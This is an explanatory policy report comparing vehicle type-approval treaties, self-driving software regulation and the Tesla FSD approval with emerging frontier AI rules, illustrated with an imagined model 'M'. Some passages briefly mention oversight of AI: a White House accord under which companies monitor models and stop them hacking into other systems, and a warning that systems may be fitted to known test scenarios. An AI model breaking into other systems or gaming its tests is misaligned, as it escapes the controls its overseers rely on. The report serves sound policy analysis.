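Suppose Japanese inspectors buy some of the Dutch-approved lamps and find that they dazzle oncoming drivers. The inspectors cannot cancel the approval, but Article 4 requires them to inform the Dutch authority, which must make sure the fault gets fixed. If the lamps breach a technical requirement, the Dutch authority must also tell all the other parties immediately and keep them informed of what it is doing.

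Without waiting for the Dutch, Japan may ban the sale and use of the lamps on its territory until the manufacturer has corrected them. It must first consider the effect on safety, and it must report the ban to the secretariat of the treaty's committee. Other states can do the same or leave the lamps on sale.

If the fault persists after three months, the Dutch authority must withdraw the approval, temporarily or permanently. It can extend the deadline by up to three months if it gives reasons and no state that applies the regulation objects. The deadline is six months for administrative faults, such as a wrong approval mark, an inaccurate information document or poor factory controls. For these faults, Article 4 does not provide for bans by other states in the meantime.

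This procedure leaves the main decision to the authority that approved the product, which may have to admit its own mistake. It also applies only to products that differ from the approved type or don't meet the regulation. If a lamp meets every requirement but is dangerous in a way the drafters missed, states must rely on their national laws about defects or amend the regulation.

### When two authorities read a rule differently

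If an authority still cannot decide how to interpret a regulation after the fourteen-day consultation before an approval, the question goes to the WP.29 working party responsible for that regulation.

Sometimes states disagree only after an approval has been granted. Japan might believe, for instance, that the Dutch laboratory aimed the lamp wrongly during the test. The two states must then review their procedures and try to agree. If the Dutch authority admits an error, Article 4 applies. If the two states agree on a new interpretation, they notify the other states, which again have fourteen days to comment. If they cannot agree, the matter goes to the working party.

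The treaty calls this last step arbitration, although no outside arbitrator takes part. The working party's chair must make sure that the group considers the competing views, takes technical advice and reaches a unanimous decision if possible. Approval authorities must then follow the agreed interpretation. If the wording of the regulation cannot settle the matter, the working party drafts an amendment, which WP.29 treats as a priority.

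Disputes about the treaty itself can go to an arbitrator, whose decision binds the states involved. If the states cannot agree on an arbitrator within three months, either can ask the UN Secretary-General to nominate one. But a state may opt out of this procedure when it joins the treaty. The procedure also does not cover disputes over the regulations or over bans under Article 4, so no outsider could order Japan to readmit the lamp.

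### Choosing a lenient authority

The weak point of mutual recognition is that the manufacturer chooses the authority, and every other state that applies the regulation must accept the result. A strict or expensive authority may lose business to a lenient or cheap one, while most of the harm from a bad approval may occur on other countries' roads. Technical services also have an incentive to be lenient or cheap if manufacturers choose and pay them. The one-country rule does not prevent this, because a manufacturer can go to the easiest authority first. The developer of M, the imagined AI model, could do the same under a similar treaty.

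A dispute over Fiat showed how hard it can be for one European country to challenge another's approval. In 2016 German officials reported that a Fiat diesel model cut back its emissions controls after about 22 minutes, slightly longer than the official test, which lasted about 20. Italy had approved the model and maintained that it complied with the rules. Germany could not withdraw an Italian approval, so the European Commission tried to mediate, then opened legal proceedings against Italy in May 2017. By then the Volkswagen emissions fraud had damaged confidence in Europe's authorities.

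The Fiat case suggests that an authority may protect a manufacturer based in its own country, but it does not show that manufacturers seek out lenient authorities. To show that, researchers would need to compare how often each authority refuses applications, or buy products approved in different countries and retest them. The treaty gives the public no right to see the authorities' lists of refusals.

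There is some evidence of shopping around in a different part of the European system. Individual vehicle approval lets rare or unusual vehicles onto EU roads case by case if they meet national technical requirements, according to the trade publication WardsAuto. Importers use it for big American pickup trucks that lack full European type approval. According to *Monster-Pick-Ups aus den USA auf deutschen Straßen*, a press release from the German environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe, most of these trucks reach European roads through German approvals. Some would be approved in Germany anyway, because it is the EU's largest car market. But the group blames German rules and wants the government to tighten them.

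The EU responded to the emissions scandals with Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020. It left manufacturers free to choose their authority but put the authorities under more supervision:

- The Commission assesses how national authorities grant approvals and how they supervise factories and technical services.
- Each member state must check vehicles already on the market, with at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered there the year before. A country that registers two million a year must therefore test at least 50.
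- The Commission can test vehicles itself and order recalls across the EU.
- It can also fine a company up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaks the rules, unless a member state has already punished the same breach.

With these powers, the Commission no longer has to rely on the approving country to find a fault. But the fines fall on companies, so an authority that approves carelessly risks embarrassment and legal proceedings more than a financial penalty. The 1958 Agreement has no equivalent, since neither WP.29 nor the treaty's committee can buy and test a headlamp or fine its maker.

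### Why the United States and China stay outside

The United States could join the 1958 Agreement, since it belongs to the UN commission that runs it. The treaty even mentions self-certification as an alternative to type approval. But under Article 3, if the United States applied the UN lamp regulation, it would have to admit lamps with a Dutch certificate, even if they failed the US standard.

Ford or General Motors can already apply for UN approvals in any country that grants them, and can use those approvals wherever the regulation applies. This limits what American companies would gain if the United States joined. Membership would mainly open the US market to products approved abroad.

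China already requires certification before sale, so its reason for staying out is different. It uses its own national standards and certification bodies, and under the treaty it would also have to accept foreign approvals. Outside the treaty, it can copy the technical content of UN Regulations and still require Chinese tests.

Both countries belong to a second treaty, the 1998 Agreement, which produces shared technical rules but no shared approvals. A Council of the EU document calls it the "Parallel Agreement" and describes both treaties as ways to remove technical barriers to trade. The parties establish global technical regulations, which contain requirements and test methods. A party that votes for a regulation must begin its domestic procedure for adopting it, but may eventually decide not to adopt it. Each party that adopts the regulation enforces it in its own way. The EU can check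 compliance through type approval and the United States through self-certification, and neither has to accept the other's finding of compliance.

Because adoption is voluntary, it can take many years. The parties established a global regulation on pedestrian protection in 2008. According to ETSC, the EU had begun to phase in its own requirements in December 2005, but NHTSA did not propose adopting the global regulation until September 2024.

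### Recognising the other side's rules

In August 2025 the EU and the United States announced a more ambitious plan. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025) says that for cars they "intend to accept and provide mutual recognition to each other's standards". States in the 1958 Agreement rely on one another's checks against a common rule, but under this plan each side would also accept the other's rule. The EU could then admit cars that lack some of the safety features it requires and that no authority has approved.

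Safety groups objected at once. In ETSC's *Mutual recognition deal with U.S. will cost lives on Europe’s roads* (2025), the council's director, Antonio Avenoso, argued that American rules do not guarantee the automatic braking, lane-keeping assistance and pedestrian protection that Europe requires. A month earlier, he and the heads of eight other organisations had signed ETSC's *EU Must Not Follow Japan’s Lead on Vehicle Safety* (2025), which urged the EU to refuse any deal unless every vehicle sold there fully met European requirements. In ECF's *European Commission reneges on road safety promises* (2025), the European Cyclists' Federation accused the Commission of going back on a promise to campaigners.

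The objection is strongest for pedestrians and cyclists, because the United States has no comparable requirement to protect them when a car hits them. It is weaker for people inside the car, since the 2016 study for the Commission found the two markets' cars broadly equivalent in frontal and side crashes. The number of deaths would also depend on how many such cars Europeans bought and whether manufacturers removed the European features.

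Both sides made commercial arguments. Transport & Environment's *Accepting US car standards would risk European lives* warned that European jobs could be lost if carmakers built cars in the United States to the lower American standards and shipped them to Europe. The Spokesman-Review reported the view that recognition could make joint ventures between carmakers easier.

The statement did not change the law. International Business Times' *US Tariffs Deal Stokes 'Monster' Pick-up Fears In Europe* described it as non-binding, and Argus Media's *EU holds line on car CO2 goals ahead of US talks* (2025) noted that any change to car standards would require new EU legislation. Argus expected the talks to focus on how the two sides test and certify cars.

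The tariff side of the deal moved faster. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed to abolish tariffs on American industrial goods. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission welcomes political agreement on implementation of EU-US trade deal* (2026), left non-tariff barriers to further work and did not mention car standards. Parliament gave its approval in June, according to Avto-magazin's *Evropa naredila pomemben korak za preprečitev nadaljnih trgovinskih sporov, a napetosti ostajajo* (2026).

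Meanwhile the two sides argued about the pickup trucks. The Commission had drafted tighter rules for individual approval, and in December 2025 the American Automotive Policy Council complained that the draft left out American safety standards and would reduce its members' existing access. A Commission spokesperson told WardsAuto that the EU would adapt its approval rules once the two sides agreed on recognition. In April 2026 Just Auto reported that Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, had warned that the changes could jeopardise the trade deal. By late 2026 the joint statement had led to tariff cuts but not to recognition of car standards.

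### Japan's one-way concession

Japan went further, though only in one direction, after resisting the idea for decades. According to a record from Japan's Cabinet Office, the American Chamber of Commerce in Japan asked the government in 1991 to accept American manufacturers' own certification, and the government refused, saying it was itself responsible for vehicle safety.

Japan later tried comparing its rules with American ones one at a time. A letter published by its Cabinet Secretariat lists American requirements that the transport ministry had found "no less stringent" than Japan's as of April 2015, including those for full-width frontal collisions and rear-end collisions. This takes more work than recognising a whole rulebook, but it lets a country accept the rules that match its own and keep testing where they differ.

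In the trade deal of July 2025, Japan promised to accept, without additional tests, passenger cars built and certified in the United States. The transport ministry, MLIT, created a certification scheme for these cars on 16 February 2026 (MLIT, *米国製乗用車の認定制度を創設します*, 2026). Once the minister certifies a car, the law treats it as meeting Japan's safety standards. Vimal's *Japan to streamline safety approval for US-built vehicles* (2026) reported that officials would assess the American compliance documents instead of testing the car. Jiji Press's *Japan Simplifies Import Procedures for U.S.-Made Vehicles* adds that the ministry dropped extra tests for exhaust emissions and noise. Each certified car must carry a mark on the back.

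Japan has kept considerable control over these cars. Under its vehicle safety ordinance, MLIT's *道路運送車両の保安基準* (2026), the minister can attach conditions, restrictions or a time limit to a certification, and can revoke it if accepting the car under the scheme causes, or seems likely to cause, a safety or pollution problem. In this respect Japan has more freedom to act against an American car than against a headlamp with a Dutch approval. Article 4 lets Japan ban the headlamp only if it breaches the regulation.

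The scheme was meant to help American exports, but Japanese companies have used it to import cars from their own American factories. In June 2026 Nissan began taking orders for the Murano, one of the first models to use the new certification, according to News On Japan's *Nissan Begins Taking Orders for U.S.-Built Murano SUV in Japan*. Toyota will launch the Kentucky-built Camry on 23 December and hopes to sell 850 a month (Jiji Press, *Toyota Begins Taking Orders for U.S.-Made Camry*, 2026). Honda plans to offer only 250 of its Ohio-built Acura Integras, and Subaru is also importing an American-built model, according to Japan Today's *Honda to import U.S.-made Acura Integra into Japan, joining other carmakers*.

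These numbers are too small, and the scheme too new, for accident figures to show whether it has made Japanese roads more dangerous. The safety groups also feared that Japan would set a precedent. The EU announced a similar aim a month later, but by late 2026 it had not changed its rules as Japan had.

### What the Boeing 737 MAX crashes changed

Aviation regulators also rely on one another's work, but they keep more discretion. After the country where an aircraft was designed certifies it, other regulators "validate" the certificate before the aircraft can enter service under their authority. Agreements between regulators limit how much of the original assessment they repeat, and for decades many regulators relied heavily on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

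The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, after delegating much of the assessment to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor. Foreign regulators had accepted the aircraft without discovering this danger.

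After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, regulators in China and the EU did not wait for the FAA to ground the aircraft. China grounded it on 11 March 2019, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, did so the next day, and the FAA followed on 13 March. EASA then reviewed the design and ran test flights itself before letting the aircraft return. The FAA cleared it in November 2020, and EASA followed in January 2021, with some conditions of its own. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

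EASA kept its agreement with the United States, but its director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament in January 2021 that the agency would carry out more independent reviews of American projects. A vehicle authority that lost confidence in a foreign counterpart could not do the same under the 1958 Agreement. It would have to keep accepting that counterpart's approvals, and could ban only products it found in breach of the regulation. Otherwise it could give a year's notice and stop applying the regulation, but that would also end its duty to accept approvals from authorities it still trusted.

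## How do vehicle regulators approve self-driving software?

A carmaker can change the software of a whole fleet overnight, whereas a part such as a headlamp normally stays as it left the factory. Companies also usually train at least part of their self-driving software on recorded driving, much as AI developers train a model on text. Vehicle regulators have therefore begun to approve the manufacturer's procedures as well as its products. This is the closest existing precedent for approving M, the imagined AI model.

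### Approving the update process

UN Regulations 155 and 156, on cybersecurity and software updates, have been in force since January 2021. Under both, the approval authority or its technical service first audits the manufacturer's management system, meaning its procedures, responsibilities and records for cybersecurity or software updates. If the system passes, the authority issues a certificate of compliance valid for up to three years. A manufacturer without a valid certificate cannot get a vehicle type approved under that regulation.

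Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to show how it identifies threats, including those from suppliers' parts, and how it has reduced the risks in the vehicle type it wants approved. The authority tests a sample vehicle to check that it has the documented protections. After the sale, the manufacturer must watch for attacks and report at least once a year.

Regulation 156 links software to approvals through an identifier called the RXSWIN, short for "Regulation X Software Identification Number". X stands for the number of the regulation, so the software that matters for a steering approval under Regulation 79 has an R79SWIN, even if it runs on several control units. An inspector can read the identifier through the car's diagnostic port and compare it with the approval records. If the car does not store identifiers, the manufacturer must tell the authority which software versions belong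 to which approvals.

Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must assess and record whether it affects any approved system. A new music player affects none, so the company can release it. A small correction to the steering software may also need no further approval if the approved characteristics stay the same. But if the update changes a value the approval depends on, or switches on a function that was absent at approval, the manufacturer must return to the authority, which treats the update like a hardware change and requires an extension of the approval or a new one.

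The software identification number (RXSWIN) has to change only when an update leads to an extension of the existing approval or a new approval, so two cars with the same RXSWIN can run slightly different code.

The authority relies on the manufacturer to refer the right updates, so it audits the manufacturer's procedures first. Engineers can often trace which functions a change to hand-written software touches, but retraining a neural network adjusts many weights at once, so an update meant to improve driving at roundabouts might also alter how the car responds to cyclists. The rules on identifiers are still developing. According to GlobalAutoRegs, WP.29's working party on automated vehicles, GRVA, has adopted amendments to both regulations on software identification and updates.

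### The 2026 framework for automated driving

In June 2026 WP.29 adopted its first global rules for automated driving systems, which perform the entire driving task. China, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States supported them, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). WP.29 also passed 92 amendments to adapt existing regulations to vehicles with these systems, some of which have no steering wheel or pedals.

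The new rules contain few numerical limits of the kind set for headlamps. When the drafts reached WP.29 in March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that they relied more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation*, 2026).

The manufacturer first defines the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work, such as location, road type, speed limit, weather and lighting. A robotaxi company might choose one city's streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h, in daylight and without snow.

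Within that domain, the system must drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver" and pose no unreasonable risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, quotes other requirements from the draft, including that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision".

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and technology companies in the United States, objected that nobody has defined the careful driver precisely enough to measure a system against. Under draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers choose how to apply the idea and should explain their method, and no single approach is presumed to be better. Two companies could therefore meet the same requirement using different definitions of a careful driver.

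The manufacturer must also run a safety management system, which covers the product from development until after deployment and undergoes internal and external audits. A good management system does not prove that a particular vehicle is safe, so the manufacturer must also write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

The robotaxi company might claim, for instance, that its car poses no unreasonable risk to a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. It would argue that the car slows down near parked vans and can detect a person early enough to brake. The evidence could come from three kinds of test:

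- In simulation, the company can vary the pedestrian's speed, the light and the position of the van thousands of times.
- On a closed track, it can send a dummy into the path of a real car.
- On public roads, it can find out whether the car meets situations that the engineers had not thought of.

No single method is sufficient. The draft requires the manufacturer to show that its simulation is credible and to document the qualifications of the staff who work on it. ITF's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from an intergovernmental transport body, warns that when tests use a fixed set of scenarios, manufacturers may fit their systems to the scenarios they know, and that data on rare situations is scarce. It recommends that authorities keep updating the scenarios and randomise them.

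The authority mostly examines the company's evidence. It audits the management system, assesses the test environments and reviews the safety case. It may then run its own confirmatory tests. The Alliance argues that no government has the technical capacity for a review this deep, and that the draft sets no deadline or appeals procedure. The Alliance has an interest in lighter review, but regulators have admitted to a similar gap in their own expertise, as WP.29's work on AI shows.

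After deployment, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report safety-relevant incidents. Each vehicle must also record data that investigators can retrieve. The Alliance complained that the draft's injury threshold was so broad that a passenger who got a bandage from a pharmacy might trigger a report. A vague threshold would also make it hard to compare companies, since some might report far more trivial injuries than others.

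The drafters are already preparing changes. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that manufacturers should have an emergency recovery plan for failures across a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A British paper listed in GlobalAutoRegs' October documents found that some requirements had no matching assessment, and vice versa. The guidance on how to apply the rules is still a draft, which WP.29 may adopt in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

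### One framework under two treaties

WP.29 issued the framework as two regulations with the same main elements but different legal effects. UN Regulation 185 is for states that use type approval under the 1958 Agreement. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under the 1998 Agreement, whose members need not accept one another's findings.

| | UN Regulation 185 | Global Technical Regulation 26 |
|---|---|---|
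| Who decides before sale | An approval authority | Whoever national law names, such as the manufacturer in the United States |
| Acceptance abroad | Compulsory among states that apply the regulation | No obligation |
| Status in early December 2026 | Not yet in force | Established, but each state decides whether to adopt it |

Parties to the 1958 Agreement have six months to object to Regulation 185, according to a treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object. No authority can therefore grant an approval under it before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote. Nobody yet knows how different authorities will judge the same safety case.

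Regulation 185 leaves that judgement to the authority that grants the approval. During drafting, Switzerland asked whether the requirements on authorities' competence also applied to those that only receive an approval from abroad. Britain replied that they applied only to the granting authority. A small country can therefore admit automated vehicles without employing simulation specialists, but it has to trust those of the country that approved the vehicles.

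The global technical regulation leaves more to each state. Under the draft, confirmatory testing is "at the option of the Contracting Party", and a state can write the requirements into whatever kind of law it has. China told GRVA that its national regulation would build on the draft and add more detailed provisions.

The United States faces a harder problem because its vehicle standards must be objective enough for a manufacturer to certify against, and "competent and careful" is not. The Alliance supported the global regulation but described its pre-deployment review as effectively type approval, which NHTSA has no legal power to conduct. It suggested that NHTSA could instead require companies to keep safety cases and audit them after deployment. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the regulation's text into its own rules. In July 2026 NHTSA began updating its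 voluntary guidance, with proposed chapters on safety cases and management systems, and it will accept comments until July 2027.

So the two treaties share a description of good evidence but have no common rule on who must judge it or when. Even states that use approvals may keep other controls. Gardner (2026), a lawyer, notes that Britain will add its own authorisation, licensing and in-use requirements under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

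### Tesla in Europe

Tesla's software shows how European authorities handle a product that goes beyond the existing rules. In April 2026 the Dutch authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), since renamed Tesla Assisted Driving. The system can take over many driving tasks in towns and on motorways. Despite its original name, RDW classed it as driver assistance, so the driver remains responsible and must be ready to take the wheel immediately. The June framework therefore does not cover it.

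The Dutch regulator, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD on two legal bases. UN Regulation 171 covers systems that assist with steering and speed while the driver stays in charge. Where Tesla's system did not fit the harmonised rules, RDW used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation, which heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* describes as an exception for technologies that those rules do not yet cover. The manufacturer must show at least an equivalent level of safety. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla submitted documents on more than 400 requirements under the two provisions.

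An Article 39 approval is provisional and at first holds only in the country that grants it. Other EU states can choose to accept it in their own territory. If the member states' technical committee backs EU-wide authorisation, the approval becomes valid throughout the Union. If the Commission refuses authorisation, the authority that granted the approval must withdraw it six months later. Ford's hands-free motorway system had used the same article before.

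RDW examined the system for more than eighteen months. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a parliamentary debate in June, reports more than 1,000 of RDW's own test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. RDW also used Tesla's data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe, checked how Tesla had collected it, and had its own experts review the statistics. The analysis compared test cars using the system with recent Teslas that lacked it.

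This went well beyond reviewing the manufacturer's paperwork, but outsiders cannot check the result. Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that RDW withholds commercially sensitive information and that Tesla asked for the safety file to stay sealed. The drivers of the test cars may also have been more attentive than ordinary owners, which would make the system look better in the comparison than it is.

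RDW's claims became more cautious. It first called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because of its strict driver monitoring. In its June explanation, RDW said only that the system is "at least as safe", which is closer to what Article 39 requires.

To find problems after approval, RDW made Tesla report monthly instead of annually. By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch cars with the system had covered about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents". That distance is too short to reveal much about fatal crashes. At the 2024 death rate in Massachusetts, one of the safer places to drive in America, it would result in about 0.09 deaths on average, so even a system several times as deadly would probably not have killed anyone yet.

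Other countries did not simply copy the Dutch decision. In June the Finnish authority, Traficom (2026), was still making its own assessment, focusing on Finnish conditions. The German transport minister backed rapid EU-wide approval in October. In November Italy became the 12th of the 27 member states to endorse the system, according to Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*.

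For EU-wide approval, at least 15 states with 65 per cent of the Union's population must vote in favour. The committee discussed Tesla's system at two meetings without voting. Its next meeting has moved to 15 December (Reuters, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*, 2026), and the draft agenda includes a vote for the first time (Faisal, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*, 2026).

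The safety campaigners at ETSC opposed the approval in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), objecting that a committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving across Europe based on a single country's decision. The delays and the Finnish assessment suggest that governments have not treated the Dutch decision as final. But the complaint about secrecy is still valid, because citizens of other countries cannot see the evidence their governments will use to decide how to vote.

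Critics also point to America, where a congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works after people had filmed 43 drivers asleep at the wheel. RDW says the European and American versions of the software are not comparable. If so, American incidents and driving data can't prove that the European driver monitoring fails or that the European version is safe.

### What WP.29's AI group has agreed and disputed

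Neither the Tesla approval nor the June framework settled how an authority should examine a neural network. GRVA had discussed AI since at least 2021, but its members disagreed about where to start. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence : Input on AI and Vehicles Regulations* records that Canada wanted definitions before guidance, the United States asked what the exercise was meant to produce, and Russia wanted to focus on AI in automated driving systems. The members did agree that AI in vehicles had uses beyond driving.

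In March 2025 Britain and Germany proposed a separate group on AI. In a paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025), they warned that manufacturers were already presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, while authorities and technical services lacked a frame of reference for auditing how companies had developed the AI. WP.29 set up the group to review existing standards and research, write guidance on good practice and consider further work.

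The members still disagree about what the guidance should lead to. The EU insisted from the start that the guidance must not prejudge whether states need binding rules. In June 2026, the American Automotive Policy Council similarly asked for neutral, factual language that would not pre-empt regulatory requirements. The two may want this for opposite reasons, since the EU wants to keep the option of regulating and carmakers may fear that the guidance will become law.

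The original one-year plan proved too ambitious. In March 2026 WP.29 revised the group's terms of reference, although the European Commission asked whether the revision was necessary or the group just needed more time. Sweden supported the revision but said WP.29 would eventually have to clarify how authorities and technical services should assess AI. WP.29 also agreed to consider in June whether to extend the group's mandate, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

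Two proposals from October 2026 show how widely the possible answers differ. Japan wants to examine "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive. Such systems can respond flexibly and depend less on detailed maps, but investigators may struggle to reproduce a decision or find the cause of a crash. Japan therefore suggests that the drafters consider requirements specific to these systems.

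The Netherlands proposed a certified "AI management system" covering data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. Companies could then release improvements faster, because they would not have to run AI tests for each product or have model updates re-approved. But the authority would have to trust that a well-run company does not release a bad update. RDW's work on Tesla's system, which included a thousand test runs, is an argument for keeping at least some product tests.

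### From driving to general-purpose models

Much of this system could also apply to frontier AI models. An authority could audit the procedures M's developer uses to train, test and update its models, and issue a certificate that expires after three years. It could require an identifier that links the running version to an approval, and monthly reports during the first year. An AI equivalent of Article 39 would let one country admit M provisionally while the others decided whether they found its evidence convincing.

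Vehicle regulators are also considering whether they could approve an automated driving system separately from the cars that use it, as they do with tyres and lamps. A British paper from October 2026 discusses this option, which would avoid repeated assessments for different vehicle types. But the paper warns that the requirements are hard to split between supplier and carmaker, that a supplier might withhold information, and that legal responsibility could become unclear. A similar arrangement might suit companies that build products on M, but a bank that builds a service on M could run into all three problems.

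The safety case is easier to write for a car than for M because the company can limit where the car drives. If the robotaxi never operates in snow, the company need not show that it can handle snow, and if the weather changes unexpectedly, the car can often pull over. M's developer could also restrict M to one task, such as answering questions about a bank's accounts, but customers buy M because it can do many tasks, including some that the developer never considered. M can decline a request, which is a bit like pulling over, but only if it detects the danger.

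The comparison with a careful human also works better for driving, where people and software do the same job on the same roads, than for M, because no person does everything that M does. Even for tasks that people do perform, human performance can be the wrong standard. A chemist who gives one bad answer in ten thousand might seem very careful, but a model with the same error rate could give a hundred such answers for every million requests.

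Crashes are also easier to count than harms caused by M. They happen at a known place and usually leave visible damage, and their number can be divided by the distance driven to give a rate. M's developer could count requests, but a harmful answer may have its effect months later in another country, with nothing to connect the two. Unlike a car's data recorder, which is there when the crash happens, M's logs may end long before the harm occurs.

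Finally, most people on the road try to avoid collisions, and Regulation 155 treats those who attack a car's software as intruders. Some of M's paying customers, however, may want it to help them do harm, and they can try by typing a request. A regulator that borrowed the driving framework would have to add deliberate misuse to the ordinary operating conditions. The framework would therefore fit M best as a component in a narrow product with known users, and worst as the open chatbot and API that its developer plans to offer in forty countries.

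## Which system do today's frontier AI rules resemble?

Under the new UN rules for automated driving, an authority must judge the manufacturer's safety case before anyone may sell the system. For frontier AI models, most governments leave that judgement to the developer. The table sorts the main rules by who judges compliance, against what standard, and when. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until 1 January 2027.

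| Rules | Who judges compliance | Against what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | The company and an external auditor it hires | The company's own controls | During training and deployment |
| US federal testing framework (voluntary) | Federal agencies, which cannot block a release | Unpublished tests | Before release |
| California's SB 53 | The company, though the state can sue it | The company's published safety framework | At release and afterwards |
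| New York's RAISE Act | The company, though the state can fine it | The company's published safety framework | At release and afterwards |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The company and, from 2028, an independent auditor | Mainly the company's safety framework | Yearly audits |
| EU AI Act | The company, though the EU's AI Office can investigate | General duties, with a voluntary code of practice | Company's assessment before release, enforcement mostly afterwards |
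| China's generative AI measures | The company, then the internet regulator | A national standard, mostly about content | Before release to the public |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the commitment's four layers of control. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, for example in cybersecurity and biology, and to stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team must check that the monitoring works, and so must an external auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent directors receives the reports.

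The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed the first ones with the administration. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company must form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a first board review. As the standards are internal, the six companies may each set a different minimum. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

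The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes the auditor's job as "to monitor model safety". Under the accord, however, the auditor assesses only whether the controls "are operating as intended". An auditor could confirm that the developer of M, the imagined AI model, runs every filter and alarm it promised without judging whether M is dangerous. A category C technical service does similar work when it audits a car factory's controls, but another technical service will already have tested the car.

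The administration announced no means of enforcing the accord, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but thought it left other questions open. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

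### Federal tests that nobody can fail

The federal government has separately arranged to test some models before release. An executive order asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that companies can decline and that the government gains no power to approve or block a launch.

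The White House finalised the framework for these tests in August. It covers models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that it was due to exempt lower-cost open models. But the White House did not disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. CBS News (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

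These tests take place before release, as in type approval, but they have no published pass mark, and failing them has no legal consequence. They can still be useful. If federal testers found that M could break into power stations, its developer would probably want to know, and the government could start protecting the stations. But a foreign authority could hardly rely on a test result if the meaning of that result is kept secret.

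### Three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the framework requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company violates its own framework.

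M's developer therefore writes the standard and certifies its own compliance. The developer can later loosen the standard if it publishes the change and gives a reason.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank. American carmakers use almost the same phrase as a slogan for their own system. The report argues that companies should design their own safety practices because they hold much of the expertise, while government bodies verify their claims. It says this would also produce evidence for later laws, but that California still has to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". By contrast, NHTSA, the American vehicle regulator, already has contracts with laboratories and step-by-step test procedures.

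New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act will require companies to report a critical incident within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, a requirement that the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls a first among the states. The audit is more likely to catch a company that ignores its own framework than one whose framework was weak to begin with.

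John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good reason not to write detailed tests into a statute, but a less convincing one for letting each company choose how much risk is acceptable, since a state could set that limit and leave the tests to a document that officials can amend quickly.

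### The EU AI Act

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The heavier duties cover models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

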